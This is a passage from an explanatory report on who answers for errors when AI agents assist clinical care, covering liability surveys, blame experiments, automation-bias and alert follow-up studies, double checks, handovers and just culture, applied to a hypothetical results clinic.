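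In the summer of 2026, the AMA adopted a policy that AI tools for prescribing and managing care must work within a physician-led team, at the direction of the treating physician. The policy isn't law, but the AMA will lobby for laws based on it.

### How many countries have liability standards?

In November 2025, the World Health Organization's European office published a survey of AI in health care that 50 of the region's 53 countries answered. Only four of them (8%) had liability standards for AI in health, according to *Is your doctor's AI safe?* (WHO/Europe, 2025), but 64% already used AI-assisted diagnostics and half had introduced chatbots for patients. Legal uncertainty was the most common barrier to adoption, cited by 86% of countries. *UN calls for legal safeguards for AI in healthcare* (UN News, 2025) reports that nearly all the countries surveyed thought clear liability rules for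 makers, deployers and users would help.

Patients in the 46 countries outside the 8% may still have legal recourse, since ordinary negligence law can apply. The survey asked governments, not courts or injured patients. According to a later WHO report on the 27 EU countries, the data were collected from June 2024 to March 2025, before the amended AI Act and the deadline for the new directive. That report, summarised in UNRIC's *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems*, says clinicians remain legally responsible for decisions supported by technology they may not fully understand.

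### Whom the public and jurors blame

Whether patients sue may depend on whom they blame. In two experiments published in 2026, Choi, Kim and colleagues asked 299 and 602 participants to react to descriptions of a missed diagnosis at a hospital. The first experiment varied whether a doctor, an AI system or both were involved. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* reports that participants held the hospital more responsible, and were more likely to say they would take legal action, when AI was involved than when only a doctor was.

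The second experiment compared three ways of working. In the first, the AI did the main task and the doctor had only limited oversight. In the second, the doctor reviewed the AI's output. In the third, the doctor made an independent assessment and combined it with the AI's advice. Participants blamed the hospital significantly less in the third case and were less likely to say they would complain.

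The results clinic works in the second way, because the nurse reviews a finished draft. If she made her own decision before reading the draft, the process would be closer to the third. The researchers suggest that hospitals present AI as part of a collaborative process, but a clinic that did so while its nurse approved 300 drafts a day would mislead its patients. The experiments measured what people said about an imaginary case, and few people who say they would sue actually do.

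Studies of blame towards individual clinicians have mixed results. *From Assistance to Autonomy* summarises experiments in which mock jurors did not judge clinicians more harshly for following AI advice that matched standard care. But the surgeons' white paper cites a survey of the public in which clinicians were no safer from blame if they rejected AI advice to depart from standard care. So a doctor who rejects such advice and keeps to standard care may gain little protection from blame.

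Survey respondents often blame more than one party. *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a Romanian survey, found that 77.4% of respondents held the clinician responsible for a wrong AI-assisted diagnosis, 49.5% the developer and 28.3% the institution. These are opinions about dentistry, not legal findings. The institution came last, but in the haemoglobin example the clinic made the decisive mistake. A jury with similar views might blame the nurse first, and her lawyer would have to show who set the rule.

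### Does a written name protect or expose someone?

The records can help the nurse do that if they are detailed enough. A log that contains only her click makes it look as if she approved everything that followed. A log that also shows what was on her screen and what the software did by itself supports her defence. An opinion piece in Becker's Hospital Review argues that recording each override with a brief reason protects both clinicians and patients. That seems right when the reason is sound, but a record of a careless override would help the patient's lawyer.

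For the workflow owner and the clinical safety lead, the greater danger is a record of a known hazard that nobody acted on. Suppose the hazard log shows that the agent may close tasks for patients who haven't read their messages, and the clinic never started the proposed phone calls. The entry would be strong evidence that the clinic knew about the danger. If it also shows that the safety lead asked for a nurse to make the calls and an executive refused, it helps the lead but hurts the clinic. Formal qualifications can also help or hurt a defence. The surgeons' white paper suggests that certifying clinicians on specific AI tools would give them a defensible benchmark, but that clinicians who don't tell a patient they lack a certificate could be in breach of informed consent.

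Keeping fewer records to reduce legal risk would be a mistake, because a court can draw conclusions from missing records, and without them the hospital can't show that it took reasonable care. American hospitals can protect some safety analysis from use in lawsuits by reporting it to a Patient Safety Organization, but this protection doesn't cover the medical record or the agent's ordinary logs.

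The hospital should also keep the logs for longer than the six months in Article 26. A missed illness can take longer than that to be discovered, and the deleted log may have been the only evidence that the nurse never saw the earlier result. English patients usually have three years from when they learned of the injury to start a claim, and American limits vary by state. The operations lead should ask the hospital's lawyers how long to keep the logs, and stop any automatic deletion as soon as someone reports harm.

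## Does naming an accountable person prevent failures?

*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* recommends that, before anyone authorises an AI tool, hospitals document who is accountable for each stage, from building it to reviewing incidents and suspending its use. The results clinic's matrix is one such document. Naming accountable people could plausibly prevent failures, but no study appears to have compared AI-supported care with and without these named roles.

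El Arab and colleagues searched five databases up to 10 September 2026 for studies of AI agents and similar systems in nursing. None of the 28 reports they included compared accountability arrangements or evaluated what happened after an AI error. A broader review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, also found that papers argued about accountability more often than they tested it. Of its 140 papers, 27 discussed accountability, and 13 of those held that the clinician remains responsible. The case for naming an accountable person therefore rests on experiments and hospital studies that tested similar measures.

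### A trial with 96 physicians

The closest experiment divided responsibility between physicians and AI developers, not between members of a team. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians to four groups. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw ChatGPT's advice, and could change the diagnosis if the two disagreed. Three of the groups also read a statement about who was responsible, and a matching prompt appeared as they worked on each case. Nine physicians failed attention checks, which left 24 in each group:

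| Who is responsible | Final diagnoses correct | Mismatch between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| The physician alone | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Physician and developer equally | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| "Dynamic", with reminders when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Holding the physician alone responsible, which is closest to naming an accountable person, made no measurable difference to accuracy. The groups were small, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of nine percentage points to a gain of ten. Sharing responsibility equally seemed to lower accuracy, although that could be chance, and it clearly worsened the match between confidence and accuracy.

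Reminders shown at the moment of disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Similarly, a nurse might respond better to a prompt beside a doubtful draft than to a policy she read last year. Liu and Wu warn that people may start to ignore such reminders over time.

The result needs repeating before a hospital relies on it. The physicians knew which arrangement they had, and the researchers didn't measure whether anyone felt more responsible. Physicians in both the equal and the dynamic groups changed their diagnoses more often, but accuracy rose in one group and fell in the other. Liu and Wu say they used simple randomisation, but all four groups had exactly 24 people, which that method would produce only about once in 1,000 trials. The platform may have balanced the groups in a way the paper doesn't describe.

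### Does accountability reduce automation bias?

Psychologists studied this question in flight simulators long before hospitals had AI agents. Skitka's *Automation* describes a NASA-funded experiment in which 80 students monitored gauges and a map while keeping a simulated aircraft on target. Half had an automated aid that announced all but six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that accurate instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. But students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, 89 against 84, so removing it would have made their overall performance worse.

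In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. A clinic that holds a nurse accountable only for how fast she clears the queue may therefore get no safety benefit, and could make her less careful.

Results for professional pilots were less encouraging. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable did better, but this finding came from an unplanned analysis, and careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. Most nurses probably resemble the pilots more than the students. They already feel that they answer for their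 patients, so putting that responsibility in writing may add little.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes only that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins asked 40 people to manage resources together with an AI agent. The half who expected to have to justify their strategy shared more with the agent. This shows that accountability can change how people work with an agent, but sharing resources is a different skill from noticing the agent's mistakes.

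### Answering for the process or the outcome

A clinic can hold its nurse accountable for the process, by asking whether she looked for an earlier haemoglobin result, or for the outcome, by asking whether the patient came to harm. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. People think most carefully when they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know, and that this audience is well informed and cares about accuracy and about how they reached their decision.

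An incident review usually meets few of these conditions. It takes place after the decision, the reviewers know that the patient was harmed, and the nurse can guess what they think. A monthly conversation about a random sample of her cases, including ones that went well, would meet more of them.

Accountability for the process has limits too. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three experiments in which people combined several clues into one judgement. Those accountable for the process did better than those accountable for the outcome when the task was simple, but not when it was complex. In a complex task, the meaning of one clue can depend on another. For example, a slightly low haemoglobin becomes alarming if last year's was normal. A checklist may therefore ensure that a nurse looks at both results without helping her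 see what they mean together.

People may also tell their audience what it wants to hear. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with staff of several advertising agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. This is an argument against having the workflow owner answer only to a finance director, who may prefer to hear about the hours saved.

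### When two clinicians receive the same alert

The best evidence from ordinary care comes from a veterans' hospital in Houston. *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues) tracked 1,196 electronic alerts about seriously abnormal scans between November 2007 and June 2008. After four weeks, 92 alerts (7.7%) had received no follow-up. Most of these raised suspicion of a new cancer, and 11 patients turned out to have one.

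Opening an alert didn't ensure that anyone acted on it. Clinicians failed to follow up 7.3% of the alerts that somebody had opened and 9.7% of those that nobody had, a difference that could be due to chance. The results clinic could have the same problem, because its record shows that a nurse clicked on a draft but not what she did about it.

Alerts sent to two clinicians had about twice the odds of receiving no timely follow-up as alerts sent to one (odds ratio 1.99, 95% confidence interval 1.06 to 3.48). For example, if 6% of alerts to one clinician went without timely follow-up, about 11% of alerts to two would. The researchers counted an alert as followed up if either clinician acted, so a second recipient should have made follow-up more likely. They suggest that each clinician may have assumed the other was dealing with it. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency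 to do less when others could also act. Seven of the clinicians the researchers phoned said, without being asked, that somebody else was responsible.

However, the hospital sent a second alert only if someone other than the patient's regular primary care clinician, such as a trainee or a specialist, had ordered the scan. Those patients already had more people involved in their care, and the person who ordered the scan might never see them again. The statistical analysis adjusted for some differences between alerts, but it can't rule out that follow-up was more likely to fail for these patients regardless of how many people got the alert.

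A second study at the same hospital shows that naming one person can be worse than naming two. *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records* (Singh, Wilson and colleagues, 2009) examined tests for hidden blood in the stool, which can be a sign of bowel cancer. When the laboratory couldn't tell who had ordered a test, it entered a member of its own staff as the ordering clinician. The software should also have alerted the patient's primary care clinician, but a wrong setting prevented this. The alert went only to the laboratory staff member, who didn't know that nobody else had received it.

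Of 117 alerts addressed to the laboratory, 29.9% had no timely follow-up, compared with 4.5% of other alerts. After the hospital corrected the setting, the rate for laboratory-addressed alerts fell to 5.4%. The drop was immediate and lasted for the four months the researchers checked, while the rate for other alerts barely changed, so the correction is the likely cause. The record had always contained a name, but that person wasn't treating the patient, and adding a second recipient helped because the new recipient could act on the alert.

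Written procedures don't always make clear who is responsible for a task. In *Emergency Physicians' Views of Direct Notification of Laboratory and Radiology Results*, 46 of 61 emergency physicians said their department had standard procedures for notification of abnormal results, but 26 of 60 said it wasn't always clear who should tell the patient. Most thought the physician who ordered the test should tell the patient, and most also thought the primary care clinician should follow up the result, whoever had ordered it. A hospital can sensibly divide the work this way if the primary care clinician knows the test was done.

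Missed follow-up also has causes other than unclear responsibility. Primary care clinicians interviewed for *Delayed or failure to follow-up abnormal breast cancer screening mammograms* mentioned unclear responsibility, overloaded inboxes and poor exchange of information between organisations. Naming an accountable person does not relieve an overloaded inbox and may add to it.

### Double checks and handovers

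Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these. Nurses nearly always complied, but the second nurse worked independently in only 36 cases. In most of the others, the second nurse already knew what the first had found. Required double checks had no significant association with errors. When nurses chose to double-check a medicine that didn't require it, errors were less likely, perhaps because these nurses were more careful in general.

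The second signature made two people accountable, but it didn't make either check independent. El Arab and colleagues note that, with AI too, a required signature doesn't show that the reviewer had the time, information or power to intervene. Skitka's group also found that two-person crews in the simulator missed as many unannounced events as people working alone. Both results support hiding the first nurse's decision from a second reviewer.

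Results for handovers are more encouraging. I-PASS is a method for passing patients from one shift to the next. The outgoing doctor states how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what needs doing and says what might go wrong. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) compared 10,740 admissions at nine children's hospitals before and after I-PASS was introduced. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%.

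Having the incoming doctor accept a list of tasks aloud may have reduced errors by making responsibility clearer. But the hospitals also introduced training, observation with feedback, and a campaign to keep staff interested, any of which could have reduced errors without making responsibility clearer. Comparing the hospitals can't show which part worked, because all nine introduced the whole bundle. To test the task list, a study would have to compare hospitals given only the training with hospitals given both the training and the list.

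Programmes for following up spots on the lung have the same problem. *Interventions to Improve Adherence to Clinical Guidelines for the Management and Follow-Up* describes one that combined standard labels in radiology reports, automatic referral, review by a team of specialists and a care coordinator who made sure the review happened. The odds of an early-stage lung cancer diagnosis were 24% higher with the programme. The coordinator was a named person with a specific duty, but might have achieved much less without the automatic referrals that identified which patients to track.

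### How a name could help

Naming an accountable person could prevent failures by making that person pay attention. The student experiments support this. The study of pilots suggests that the benefit is smaller for professionals who already feel accountable.

Naming the workflow owner as accountable could also make her prepare. If she knows before the agent starts work that she will have to explain every wrongly closed task, she has a reason to ask then about patients who don't read their messages. The studies of alerts and simulators can't measure this benefit, because their participants couldn't redesign the system. It may well be the largest benefit, since the decisive mistake in the haemoglobin example was made before the nurse saw the draft.

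The third possible benefit is faster escalation, because staff know whom to call. A randomised trial in *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* used health records to find patients whose follow-up was late. The researchers emailed the clinician, then phoned, and finally informed the clinical director. More patients got timely follow-up, but many clinicians didn't respond, so the researchers recommended a backup. When Meyer, Murphy and Singh (2016) tested emails followed by phone calls, only about 11% of clinicians acted in response to the emails, even though each email went to a specific clinician about a specific patient. Staff therefore need a deadline for the named person to respond and a next person to call.

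### How it could backfire

In a review of accountability at work, Hall (2015) describes a "dark side" that includes wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations. In a blended team, the greatest danger is holding someone accountable for something they have no authority over. The case of the laboratory employee in Houston shows that a system can fail this way, although nobody there was blamed. El Arab and colleagues raise the concern that nurses might have to answer for AI outputs they can't control, but they don't present this as a study finding.

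Naming an accountable person can also make scapegoating easier, because after someone is harmed, a manager may look up the name in the matrix and stop investigating. Naming a role also doesn't always settle who should answer for a failure. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* mentions a hospital study in which radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lungs, but it was still unclear who was responsible for 12 missed diagnoses.

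People who fear blame may protect themselves in ways that harm patients. Suppose the nurse in the results clinic normally sends 15 of 300 drafts a day to a physician, who spends five minutes on each. If she starts sending 60 out of fear of blame, the physician's daily review time grows from 75 minutes to five hours. Urgent cases then wait behind ones the nurse could have handled herself.

Fear of blame also discourages people from reporting errors. If a nurse approves an agent's incorrect message and later corrects it without reporting the error, the operations lead won't learn of the mistake, and the clinic's error rate will appear to improve.

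### Just culture

The usual response to these dangers is *just culture*, a policy of judging what a person did and why, instead of how badly the patient was hurt. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who helped to introduce the idea in American health care, recommends supporting people who make honest slips, coaching those with risky habits that seemed harmless, and punishing only recklessness, when someone knowingly takes a serious and unjustified risk.

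Investigators often also ask a question from the psychologist James Reason, which is whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same in that situation. Another nurse with the same screen and 96 seconds per draft would probably have approved the haemoglobin message too. Disciplining the first nurse would then protect nobody, and the clinic should change the screen, the workload or the rule on closing tasks. The answer might be different for the workflow owner if colleagues had repeatedly warned her that patients were being missed and she ignored them to clear the backlog.

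Under just culture, the nurse still has to explain what she saw and did, but she can do so without expecting punishment for an honest mistake.

The evidence mostly concerns reporting. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that required air traffic controllers to report safety incidents and protected them from punishment and publicity when they did. Reports rose from about 15 a year to about 980 in the first year, though the increase can't all be attributed to the protection, because the law also made reporting compulsory. Amy Edmondson (1996) studied eight hospital units and expected the better-led nursing teams to have fewer drug errors. They had more recorded errors, and she concluded that their staff were more willing to admit and discuss mistakes. With only eight units, other differences between them could also explain the pattern.

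Neither example shows that fewer people came to harm. But they do show that a hospital can't judge a blame policy by the number of reported errors, because a better policy may raise that number. The hospital would have to measure harm independently, for instance through the safety lead's samples of closed tasks.

### From cockpits and inboxes to AI agents

The simulator results apply only partly to the nurse. Students with the automated aid could check it by glancing at instruments they knew were always right, so they could catch its mistakes just by trying harder. The nurse had no such instrument to show her the missing haemoglobin result. Accountability can make her more willing to look for errors, but she still won't know where to look. She is also caring for real patients and could lose her job, which may make her more careful than a student, or more defensive.

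The Houston studies are a better guide because clinicians there did nearly the same work as the results clinic, making sure that somebody acts on an abnormal test. Whether software or a person sends an alert, two people can each leave the case to the other, or the alert can go to someone who can't act on it. But the Houston study of scans covered about five alerts a day across a whole hospital clinic, so naming someone may have less effect when one nurse has 300 drafts to review.

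In Houston an unread alert also stayed on the clinician's screen for up to two weeks, whereas the agent closed the man's task as soon as the nurse approved the message. A person can't catch a problem in a case she no longer sees, however attentive she is. For actions that the agent takes alone, the accountable person therefore has to be someone who can change the rule beforehand or who regularly searches for missed patients.
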